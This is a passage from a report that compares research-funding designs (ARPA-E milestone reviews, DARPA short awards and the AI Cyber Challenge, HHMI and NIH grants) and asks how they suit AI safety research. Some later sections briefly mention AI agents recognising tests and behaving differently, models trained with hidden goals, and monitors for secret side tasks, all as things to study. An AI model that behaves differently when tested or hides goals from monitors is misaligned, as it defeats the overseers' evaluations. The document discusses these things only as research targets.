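Milestones follow from each programme's numerical targets. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives the example of a 2010 programme on batteries for electric cars. The programme aimed for battery systems that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Ten teams shared $35 million in funding.

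Every quarter the team submits a report and meets the programme director, who rates the project's technical progress, costs, schedule and overall status green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track. Yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover. Red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

When a team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team meets its targets easily, the director may make later ones harder or bring them forward. Changing a project's milestones, budget or length in response to results while it runs is called active project management.

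Quarterly reviews take a lot of staff time. A programme director can support roughly 20 projects, which means about 80 reviews a year, and ARPA-E hires technical contractors to help.

### What happened to the projects

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects that ARPA-E ended early | 25 of 440 |
| Average change in budget | up $0.2 million |
| Average change in length | half a year longer |
| Projects with at least one milestone change | at least 45% |
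| Quarterly ratings | 55% green, 38% yellow, 7% red |
| Projects that never had a red quarter | 61% |
| Projects that were green throughout | 9% |

Early termination was rare, but the exact rate is uncertain. The National Academies describe all 440 projects as completed, so the 25 terminations give a rate of 5.7%. Elsewhere they count 471 projects begun by the end of 2015, of which only 234 had finished. If all 25 terminations were among those 234, the rate was nearly 11%.

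The milestone figure is an underestimate because ARPA-E's database records only the creation and deletion of milestones. If a programme director kept a milestone but changed its target or date, the change was often not recorded. Even so, 17% of projects averaged at least one recorded change a year.

All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their last quarter. This fits the National Academies' view that projects were usually terminated for missing milestones.

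Goldstein and Kearney compiled these data as consultants to the National Academies. In *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), they found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timetable were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up the same size.

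That last result suggests that staff were cutting the weaker projects. If they had chosen at random, one might expect the shortened projects to do about as well as others of their final size. But the cut itself could also have hurt the projects, since a team that plans for three years and gets two may lose the year in which it meant to write up its results.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E was more likely to expand projects' budgets and timetables than to reduce them, and that projects with good ratings were likely to receive more money.

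### Why the right to stop is worth money

Goldstein and Kearney describe the powers of ARPA-E's staff as real options. A financial option is the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. A real option similarly gives a funder the right to abandon, shrink or expand a project after learning more about it, and one can calculate the value of that right.

Suppose a three-year project costs $1 million a year and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth $12 million. A funder that has to pay for all three years expects to lose $0.6 million (0.2 × 12 − 3 = −0.6). Now suppose a review after the first year reliably shows whether the project will succeed, and the funder can stop if it won't. The funder then spends the remaining $2 million only if the project will succeed and expects to gain $1 million (0.2 × (12 − 2) − 1 = 1), so the option to stop makes the project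 worth funding.

The right to end a project early is worth more when the project's outcome is more uncertain. In all three rows below, the expected value of the result is $2.4 million.

| Chance of success | Value of a success | Expected gain without the right to stop | Expected gain with a reliable review after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 million | −$0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| 20% | $12 million | −$0.6 million | $1.0 million |
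| 10% | $24 million | −$0.6 million | $1.2 million |

The right to expand a project adds value in the same way. If another $1 million would make a success in the middle row worth $3 million more, the funder can spend it only on successes, which raises the expected gain by $0.4 million.

A funder gains little from being able to stop projects if its reviews are unreliable. If the review is correct only 80% of the time, for good and bad projects alike, the expected gain in the middle row falls from $1 million to about $0.3 million.

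A funder that can leave a bad project after a year can also afford to fund more risky proposals than one that has to pay to the end. About half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest scores from outside reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, the projects with low scores did as well on average as the others.

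### A rule of two red quarters

ARPA-E has no fixed rule for ending projects, but the National Academies published a table that can be used to estimate what such a rule would do. For each overall rating a project can receive in one quarter, the table gives the chance of each rating in the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
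| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If ARPA-E ended every project after two red quarters in a row, and each rating depended only on the one before it, ARPA-E would end 66 of every 100 projects that turned red. But 34% of those 66 would have left red in the next quarter if they had continued.

A more patient rule gives these results:

| Project ends after | Projects ended, of 100 that turn red | Of these, would have left red one quarter later |
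|---|---|---|
| 2 red quarters | 66 | 22 |
| 3 red quarters | 44 | 15 |
| 4 red quarters | 29 | 10 |

Waiting longer before ending a red-rated project spares more projects, but it does not make the decision more accurate. Under every version of the rule, a third of the ended projects were about to leave red. If a project's next rating depends only on its current one, a project that has been red for a year is as likely to recover next quarter as one that has just turned red. A long red spell helps predict whether a project will recover only if projects differ, so that those with fixable problems recover early and the hopeless ones remain.

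The two-quarter rule would also have ended many more projects than ARPA-E did. Of all projects, 61% never had a red quarter. If two thirds of the other 39% were red again a quarter later, the rule would have ended about 26% of all projects, compared with the 6 to 11% that ARPA-E ended.

The table is consistent with the overall ratings. A project that starts green and changes rating at the table's rates for 12 quarters would be green 57% of the time, yellow 36% and red 7%, very close to the actual 55%, 38% and 7%. But this does not test whether a project's next rating depends on its earlier ratings as well as its current one. Testing that would require knowing how often projects recovered after two, three or four red quarters, and the National Academies say only that some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to full term.

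The estimate may also be wrong because projects that ARPA-E ended drop out of the data, and most were red at the time. Many would probably have stayed red if they had continued, so the true chance of staying red may be above 66% and the rule's error rate below a third. Most projects that leave red only reach yellow, which is still far from success. Some may leave red because the programme director relaxed a milestone, without any improvement in the research.

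Finally, a fixed rule would make the ratings less honest and less useful, because a programme director who believed in a project could save it by rating it yellow. The National Academies defend ARPA-E's discretion with the example of a lead researcher whose short illness or family emergency delays the work for two quarters. A rule that required a formal decision after two red quarters, but not necessarily termination, would avoid both problems fairly well.

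### How good the evidence is

These figures do not show that active project management produces better research. Testing that would require a control group of similar projects that ARPA-E did not actively manage, which the National Academies consider extremely difficult to create for a government programme.

Comparisons with other funders are a weak substitute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2018), a think tank, reports that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as other Department of Energy research to yield both a patent and a scientific publication. But the department's other offices are sharply divided between basic research, which leads mainly to papers, and applied research. ARPA-E works between the two, so it would probably do well on this measure even without quarterly reviews.

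Programme directors serve three-year terms, so 70% of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found no relation between changing director and whether a project ended early, or whether it finished green or red. Records and support staff may allow a new director to take over smoothly, or the individual director may matter less than ARPA-E believes.

Projects that changed director were also more likely to file a patent application. The analysis controlled for each project's initial length but apparently not for extensions, and a longer project has more time both to change director and to file a patent application.

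Results for start-up companies are mixed. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says that companies with ARPA-E awards were patenting at twice the rate after the award, allowing for other influences. Goldstein told Federal News Network that patents are only a proxy, used because lower costs and new products take so long to appear. ITIF (2021) judges that ARPA-E has had limited success in helping teams turn a proof of concept into a commercial-scale product, partly because awards of $3 million to $4 million are too small for that. In 2020 the agency started a follow-on funding programme for its most successful projects.

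The evidence is also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Goldstein and Kearney prepared the data for the National Academies and wrote both later analyses. The 2018 paper's four authors all took part in the National Academies' review, two as committee members and two as consultants. Kearney also discloses a position at an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Nobody outside this small group seems to have checked the figures, though these ties don't make them wrong.

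### Why a green project can still be overtaken

ARPA-E rates each project against its own plan. Suppose ordinary lithium-ion batteries had fallen below $250 per kilowatt-hour in the second year of the 2010 battery programme. A team on track to reach $250 in its third year would still have earned a green rating every quarter. A programme director might have noticed and set a harder target, but the rating would not have prompted the change.

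This risk was small in energy. Battery prices would have had to halve every 18 months to fall from $1,000 to $250 in three years. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon in AI doubles about eight times in three years. A safety project could be rated green at every review and still be useless when it ends.

The law requires ARPA-E to make applicants disclose earlier work in the field, and to tell Congress each year why it funds any projects in areas where industry is already active. At every review, a safety funder could ask whether others are already working in each project's area and, if so, why it should still fund the project, since the answer may change within months.

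A safety funder that extended projects as readily as ARPA-E does would also often pay more for a less valuable result. If a late energy team gets six more months, what it finishes will probably still be useful. In AI, the time horizon grows about 2.6-fold in six months. If a safety grant was meant to produce a result one year before companies would, a six-month extension uses up half of that lead.

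ARPA-E is also slow before the quarterly reviews begin. A programme director can spend 18 months designing a programme, and a project then typically runs for up to three years. Together, these stages can take up to 54 months, or more than 12 doublings. Researchers whose ideas fit no current programme can apply to an open call, but ARPA-E holds one only about every three years.

### Can a safety funder copy only the reviews?

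Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a funder can adopt quarterly reviews without ARPA-E's other practices. They identify four that ARPA-E shares with DARPA: a flexible organisation, programmes designed by the staff who run them, individual judgement in choosing projects, and active management of those projects. They suspect that each works better alongside the others, because all four depend on talented staff with real authority, but they note that nobody has tested this for research funding. They also warn that programme directors on short terms are less accountable for their decisions, since most leave before anyone knows how their programmes turned out.

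Later research mostly supports the case for individual judgement. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with low scores did no worse, and *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews newer evidence from other funders. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After panel meetings, novel proposals were 7 to 9% less likely to receive funding than conventional ones with the same scores, so the penalty seems to have arisen when people decided as a group.

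Their review also reports that grants from the US National Institutes of Health were less likely to be renewed if their early results showed more risk-taking. ARPA-E's checks on running projects could discourage risk in the same way, since a cautious team misses fewer milestones. The economist Gustavo Manso argues on theoretical grounds that exploratory research needs tolerance for early failure. Azoulay and colleagues reply that exploration at ARPA-E happens mainly at the level of the programme director, who can tolerate one project's failure because there are others.

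### Which safety research fits the model

Azoulay and colleagues say this model requires research that has a mission with measurable goals and intermediate targets. They doubt that an American project to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain qualifies, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain.

The technology should also be young. As a technology matures, its performance typically improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against research effort. The model suits the start of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it.

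The last condition is that something prevents private companies from developing the technology on their own. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. Drug development has a much clearer path, in which a start-up takes a drug through early trials and a larger company then buys it.

The 2018 paper does not discuss AI safety, but its conditions separate some kinds of safety research from others.

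| Safety research | Measurable goals? | Young technology? | Would companies neglect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that detect an AI system's hidden side tasks | yes, such as the share detected at a fixed rate of false alarms | yes | partly, since companies need monitors for their own systems |
| Software with a proof that it behaves as specified | yes | yes, but maturing fast | less and less |
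| Independent tests for dangerous abilities | yes, but the tests soon become too easy | yes | yes, since a company cannot test itself independently |
| Explaining how a model reaches its answers | only for narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw that someone planted | yes | partly |
| Theory of what would make an AI system trustworthy | rarely | no, closer to basic research | probably, since it is far from any product |

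Independent testing and monitoring fit quarterly milestones best, but their targets still have to allow for AI progress. A milestone such as "detect 90% of the hidden side tasks attempted by this model" will be out of date before the grant ends. If the milestone instead refers to the strongest model available on the day of the review, the project's rating will fall when AI advances faster than the team. The quarterly colour ratings would then identify some overtaken projects, though the funder would still have to check whether somebody else had already built a better monitor.

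Theoretical research is the least suited to quarterly ratings. A programme director could ask for a set number of papers or proofs per quarter, but the ratings would then mainly measure how well the team had predicted its own pace. A theorist who discovered in the second quarter that the original question was the wrong one would get a red rating for it.

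## DARPA: short exploratory awards and a prize contest for AI

DARPA, the American defence agency that ARIA and ARPA-E were modelled on, has funded AI research without a three-year commitment. Its AI Exploration scheme makes small awards of up to 18 months. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest, DARPA chose a result it wanted, built a test for it and paid the teams that scored best, whatever methods they used.

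### A million dollars and 18 months

When DARPA launched the scheme in 2018, it wanted research to start within three months of each call for proposals (DARPA, *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts*, 2018). Under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019), each call covers one narrow topic and stays open for at least 30 days. A successful team spends three to nine months on a feasibility study. DARPA can then pay for a second phase of nine to 15 months, in which the team builds a proof of concept. The two phases together may cost up to $1 million, including anything the team contributes.

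DARPA intends to make awards within 90 days of publishing a call. To save time, it makes applicants use standard templates and read a model contract before they apply. The contract is an "other transaction", a legal form exempt from the main federal purchasing rules. DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone the team completes.

If DARPA meets its target, the whole cycle takes about 21 months. If AI's time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about 30-fold in that period, compared with about 1,400-fold in the 45-month cycle of a three-year grant.

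The split into phases also means that an AI Exploration project with only a first-phase award ends unless DARPA decides to continue it, whereas an ARPA-E project continues unless somebody acts to end it. DARPA may award both phases at the outset, but it then loses this advantage. DARPA says it decides whether to fund the second phase based on the results of the first and the money available, so the rules don't require anyone to consider whether AI progress has overtaken the project.

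DARPA's announcements state the 90-day target but do not report how long awards took. The *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* for December 2024 to December 2025 kept the same limits on award size and length, so the agency presumably found the format useful.

A similar DARPA scheme gives some reason to doubt the speed. DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017) set a target of under 90 days from having an idea to signing a contract, and hoped to cut this to 75 days eventually. DARPA now promises awards within 120 days of publishing a call, according to its current page, *Disruptioneering acquisition technique to make awards in fewer than 120 days*. The new limit is longer than the original target, even though it is counted from a later point. In a call published in October 2026, applicants had 61 of the 120 days to submit a full proposal, which left DARPA 59 days to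 choose the winners and sign contracts.

### Short awards for AI safety

DARPA's newest short awards, offered through the AI Forge programme, are for subjects central to AI safety: interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), control (keeping AI systems within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI.

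DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities to expect projects of up to a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. Universities submit a five-page summary, and the best teams present at a pitch day. The programme provides cloud computing and AI models separately from project budgets, which should make it easier for a team to switch to a better model during the project.

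| Scheme | Maximum award | Maximum length | Target time to award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exploration | $1 million | 18 months | 90 days from the call |
| Disruptioneering | $2 million in a call on high-assurance AI | varies by call | 120 days from the call |
| AI Forge, first cycle | $1.5 million | 12 months | none stated |

DARPA promises to update *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the research questions, every six months. New calls should follow at about the same interval, so a team whose question has gone out of date need not wait years for a better one.

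Starting the programme took much longer. The American government called for it in the AI Action Plan in July 2025, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026, and the notice to universities followed in June. At the same rate, the time horizon doubled about two and a half times between the plan and the notice. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, but GovSignals still lists no active projects.

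Universities may cause some of the delay. DARPA asked each one whether it had ever signed a similar subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, which terms usually delayed signing.

### A contest in stages

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams built AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the Linux kernel, so they knew what there was to find.

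The main study of the contest is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Some of them work at the winning team's university or at a company that helped run the contest, but they had access to the full results and the finalists' code.

Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the final. In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA tested their systems on the same five programs. According to AIxCC, each of the top seven teams found flaws of more than one type. Each of the seven received $2 million and a year to improve its system (DARPA, 2024). In return, they had to agree to release their systems as open-source software after the final. The top three teams in the August 2025 final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

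Because the contest eliminated teams in stages, DARPA chose whom to support in the second year by testing working systems, whereas a grant panel has to choose from proposals. The organisers could also improve the test between rounds. In the semifinal, a system could repair only flaws it had found itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers changed this for the final. They also held three unscored practice rounds, in which they and the teams found faults that could have spoiled the scored round.

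Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the AI models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), each company gave every finalist technical support and $50,000 in credits to use while developing its system. During the scored final, which lasted about 143 hours, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

### What the systems achieved

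| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 (DARPA) or 25 (Zhang and colleagues) |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected this to 63. It also announced that teams had repaired 68% of the flaws they found, but the figure is actually 68% of all planted flaws. These totals combine seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. The winner submitted 43 correct proofs that a flaw existed and 31 correct repairs.

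The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including an assessment of somebody else's bug report. It also gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and AI models, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues' results, which leave out duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions, at more than $800 each. Duplicates may explain the gap, because one system proved the same flaw over 1,200 times before it crashed.

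Dividing the total by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is too high an estimate for a single system because seven teams often repaired the same flaws. None of these figures includes the prize money or the cost of developing the systems.

### Better models or better engineering?

On METR's trend, AI's time horizon grew about sevenfold between the semifinal and the final. But the finalists also had another year of work, $2 million each and at least ten times as much in model credits. The programs and rules had changed too. Isolating the effect of better models would require running the 2024 systems with 2025 models on the same flaws. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

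Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the final's 63 planted flaws ordinary tools could find or repair. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 33 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. A simple agent built for security repairs repaired 31, and the two agents together repaired 36. The repair tests were easier than the contest because the researchers gave both agents a working proof of each flaw.

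The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed and repaired 16 that neither agent had repaired. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra discoveries mainly to language models, because most teams beat the fuzzer but only a few had improved its conventional parts. The 16 extra repairs are better evidence of the teams' own engineering, since the two agents already had a capable model. However, the agents had repaired nine flaws in the laboratory that no team repaired.

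Engineering also explains much of the ranking. Every team could use models from the same companies, yet Team Atlanta won with 393 points and Trail of Bits came second with 219. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had been reliable. Spending more on models was not essential either. Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models, and five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits.

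The line between models and engineering is already blurred, though, because AI wrote more than 90% of the fourth-placed team's code.

### Why AI progress helped the contest

DARPA set the goal and the test but let teams choose the method, so it didn't have to predict how good AI models would be by 2025. When a better model came out, teams could add it to their systems and score more points, so progress in AI made their existing work more valuable. Much of what the AIxCC teams built, such as the software that schedules work and checks repairs, was useful with any model. ARIA's cancelled £18 million award, by contrast, lost value as AI advanced.

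A contest can still pay for something that companies would soon have produced. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company called too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. Former finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their own systems did similar work at a much lower price. They are hardly neutral, since one of them, Theori, sells its system. In the contest, the finalists' systems also relied on models from companies such as Anthropic. DARPA clearly gained open code that anybody can inspect and run with a newer model.

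After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who found and repaired flaws in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects. DARPA had paid out $830,000 and did not have to pay the other $570,000. A prize has a simple built-in stopping rule, because teams are paid only if they produce results.

Getting people to use the systems has been harder. Theori had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or water companies. The teams also had to adapt their systems to write human-readable reports, which was not necessary for the contest's automated scoring.

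### The limits of a prize

A prize moves the financial risk from the funder to the teams. The semifinal and final prizes totaled $22.5 million, an average of about $540,000 per team, but 35 of the 42 teams got none of it. A company can treat an unsuccessful entry as a business expense, but a university group without other funding may be unable to pay its staff before the results are announced. Small first-stage grants would help, but they would bring back some of the application process that a prize avoids.

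The test also has to measure whether a repair is correct. When Zhang and colleagues checked Claude Code's repairs by hand, 20 of the 53 that had passed all the automatic checks were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying flaw in place. Checking the two agents' repairs took two person-weeks, and the work would grow quickly in a large contest.

Finally, new models can make a test too easy. Ordinary tools could already solve about half of the final's tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers enter their own baseline system in future contests. A funder could also pay only for results that the best off-the-shelf model cannot achieve on the day of the test. DARPA would have paid for 16 of the 43 repairs under that rule, with the two laboratory agents as the baseline.

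### Which safety questions could have a prize?

DARPA did not choose a prize for AI Forge, even though AIxCC had finished less than a year earlier. DARPA writes in the programme's report that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use. Capable agents may learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A prize based on such a benchmark could reward a team for making an AI system merely look safe.

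Prizes best suit safety questions where, as in AIxCC, the organisers can plant something and know the right answer. They could train a model to have a hidden goal and pay teams to discover it, or give agents secret side tasks and score monitors on how well they detect them. Robustness is suitable too, because rival teams can attack each other's defences. But AIxCC had a useful check on its planted flaws, because the same systems also found real ones. A contest about deceptive AI would need confirmed cases of real deception for a similar check, which are much harder to collect than software bugs.

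The results of a safety research prize can quickly become outdated, as the Inverse Scaling Prize showed. In 2022 it offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded third prizes to 11 tasks and gave no first or second prizes. Google researchers then tested a larger model and found that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again with size. Because the entries described how particular models behaved, a better model could make them obsolete, whereas it would have made an AIxCC entry stronger.

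## Howard Hughes and NIH grants: what longer commitments do to research

A prize pays nothing for a good attempt that fails, and ARPA-E's quarterly reviews can end a project that falls behind. Both may push researchers towards methods they already know will work. The main evidence for this comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mostly funds specific projects and decides every few years whether to renew them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, picks promising scientists, funds them for about five years at a time and leaves them largely free to choose their work.

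### Why researchers play safe

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and can use either a known method or a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first. If it succeeds, the researcher learns that it is better than the known one and keeps using it. The funder sees the results but not which method the researcher chose.

Suppose each period lasts a year and the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35% chance of being a real advance that succeeds every year, and otherwise it always fails. A researcher who uses the known method in both years can expect one success. A researcher who tries the new method first, and goes back to the known one if it fails, can expect 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes. Trying the new method first is slightly better for the funder, but whether it is better for the researcher depends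 on which successes the funder rewards.

| Funder's rule | Rewarded successes, known method | Rewarded successes, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards every success, guarantees two years | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Rewards every success, ends funding after a failed first year | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Rewards only a first-year success | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Rewards only a second-year success, guarantees two years | 0.50 | 0.675 |

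The first rule favours exploring, but by so little that a little extra effort would cancel the advantage. Under the second and third rules, the researcher does better with the known method, because ending the grant after a failed first year removes the chance to recover, which an explorer is more likely to need. Exploring is clearly better under the fourth rule, because the researcher loses nothing if the first year fails and learns which method to use next if it succeeds.

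In Manso's full model, too, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success alone. It may even pay for an early failure, if that failure is a good sign that the researcher tried something new.

The researcher also has to believe the funder's promise. The funder may do better to stop after a failed first year, and a researcher who expects this will choose safe projects from the start. Manso gives the example of Bank of America, which let a team test new services in 25 branches with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, which the team's leader explained by saying, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

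Reviews still matter. Manso finds that feedback is essential for exploration. In the example, a researcher who stayed with the new method without ever learning how the first year had gone could expect only 0.7 successes.

The threat of termination can also help if the main danger is that researchers will do too little work. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) addresses this danger, which arises because funders cannot easily observe how grantees use their money, and favours grants paid in stages. Whether a funder should threaten to end grants early therefore depends partly on whether its grantees are more likely to be lazy or cautious.

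Manso's argument also complicates the case for ARPA-E's right to stop projects. If scientists expect early termination, they may never propose projects that take a long time to show promise. The calculation of what the right is worth does not account for this effect on the supply of projects. The science blog Nintil makes the same objection to a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which recommends funding many projects and ending the unpromising ones early.

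Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory and found that subjects explored more when the payment scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success. But a laboratory game puts nobody's career at risk, so the comparison between HHMI and NIH matters more.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) compared HHMI investigators with scientists who relied on the NIH's standard grant, the R01. Manso was helping to test his own theory, and Azoulay also co-wrote the 2018 paper on ARPA-E's model.

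| | NIH R01 | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | a project with planned results | a person |
| Usual length | 3 to 5 years | 5 years, though 3 or 7 for some ranks |
| First review | as strict as later ones | fairly lenient |
| Material for the review | a long list of achievements | five best papers and a short plan |
| After a refusal | funding stops | two more years of reduced funding |
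| Feedback | limited | detailed, from eminent scientists |

Azoulay and colleagues open with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway. Four years later it had worked, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't got good data in time. The story also shows that a project grant can leave a determined scientist a good deal of freedom.

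HHMI ended the appointments of 15.5% of the investigators in the study after their first term and 28% of the rest after their second, or about 39% over two terms. Publishing more papers improved an investigator's chances at the second review but made no measurable difference at the first, which is close to the approach recommended in Manso's theory.

### How the study matched its scientists

The study covers 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, because the HHMI investigators were already exceptional and a random sample of NIH grantees would have been a poor match. The prizes were small, about 35% of a typical R01, and the winners still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, mainly from the NIH.

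The next step was to estimate each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, gender, degree, career age and type of laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues dropped four investigators whose records were too good for anyone in the other group to match, and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. They then gave each remaining prize winner a weight in proportion to

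p / (1 − p),

where p is the estimated chance of appointment. A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of one ninth. The comparison group therefore consists mainly of people whom HHMI might well have chosen. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

| Outcome after appointment | Estimated effect of HHMI |
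|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier paper | 35% more |
| Average age of the papers' subject keywords | about 3% lower |

The effect in the table is larger for more highly cited papers, as one would expect if investigators were taking bigger risks. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after appointment, and HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon would double 11 to 14 times over those four or five years.

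The fourth row matters most for Manso's theory, because a funder that merely picked the best scientists would not expect them to produce more failures. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because with the same kind of weighting, HHMI's investigators published about 25% more papers overall, so the share of poorly cited papers rose by less than a tenth. When Azoulay and colleagues instead counted papers in the bottom quarter by citations, the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect.

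They measured novelty using the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. A keyword's age is the number of years since it first appeared in any paper. The keywords were about 23 years old on average, so a 3% difference is only seven or eight months. HHMI investigators also reused about 10% fewer of their own earlier keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. These measures all suggest more exploration, though none of the changes is large.

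### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The estimate for the most cited papers is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%. The estimate also depends on the method, since a simple before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44%.

Selection is the most serious problem. HHMI did not provide data on scientists who narrowly missed an appointment, so the weights can only adjust for differences that the study measured. Before their appointments, HHMI's investigators had on average published 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. Nintil argues that a gap this large is hard to correct with statistics, and calls the headline effect "perhaps too good to be true". Subtracting the earlier papers from the career averages gives a ratio of about 3.0 after appointment, a rise of 30%, which is still large but much less than a doubling. The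 selection committee may also have chosen scientists who were about to try something new anyway.

HHMI's investigators also had more money. Nintil puts HHMI's support at about $1 million a year per investigator, while the average NIH R01 grant in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Per dollar, HHMI's investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure of productivity if truly creative ideas are scarce. That is fair, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to know whether funding one scientist on HHMI's terms does as much good as funding several on ordinary terms.

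Prestige seems a less likely explanation. If scientists cited investigators more often only because of the HHMI title, citations to the investigators' older papers should also have risen after the appointment. Azoulay found in separate work that this effect was very modest.

The difference in length between NIH and HHMI funding has also shrunk. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 as a three-year grant, using data from before 2002. Nintil finds that fewer than 10% of R01s run for three years or less and that most now last about five. HHMI has since extended its terms to seven years.

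Nobody knows how far HHMI's model could expand. The study provides no evidence about scientists of more ordinary talent, and the detailed feedback takes up the time of the elite scientists on the panels. The NIH runs a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, but it has only about 11 winners a year, by Nintil's count.

HHMI combined longer terms with a lenient first review, a gentle exit, better feedback, freedom to change direction and more money, so the comparison with NIH cannot show how much of the effect came from the longer terms.

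### Asking professors what they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, varied the length of a grant independently of its size. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and used the answers of 4,175. Each professor imagined receiving a grant with a randomly drawn amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a randomly drawn length, from 2 to 10 years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, or more accurate results.

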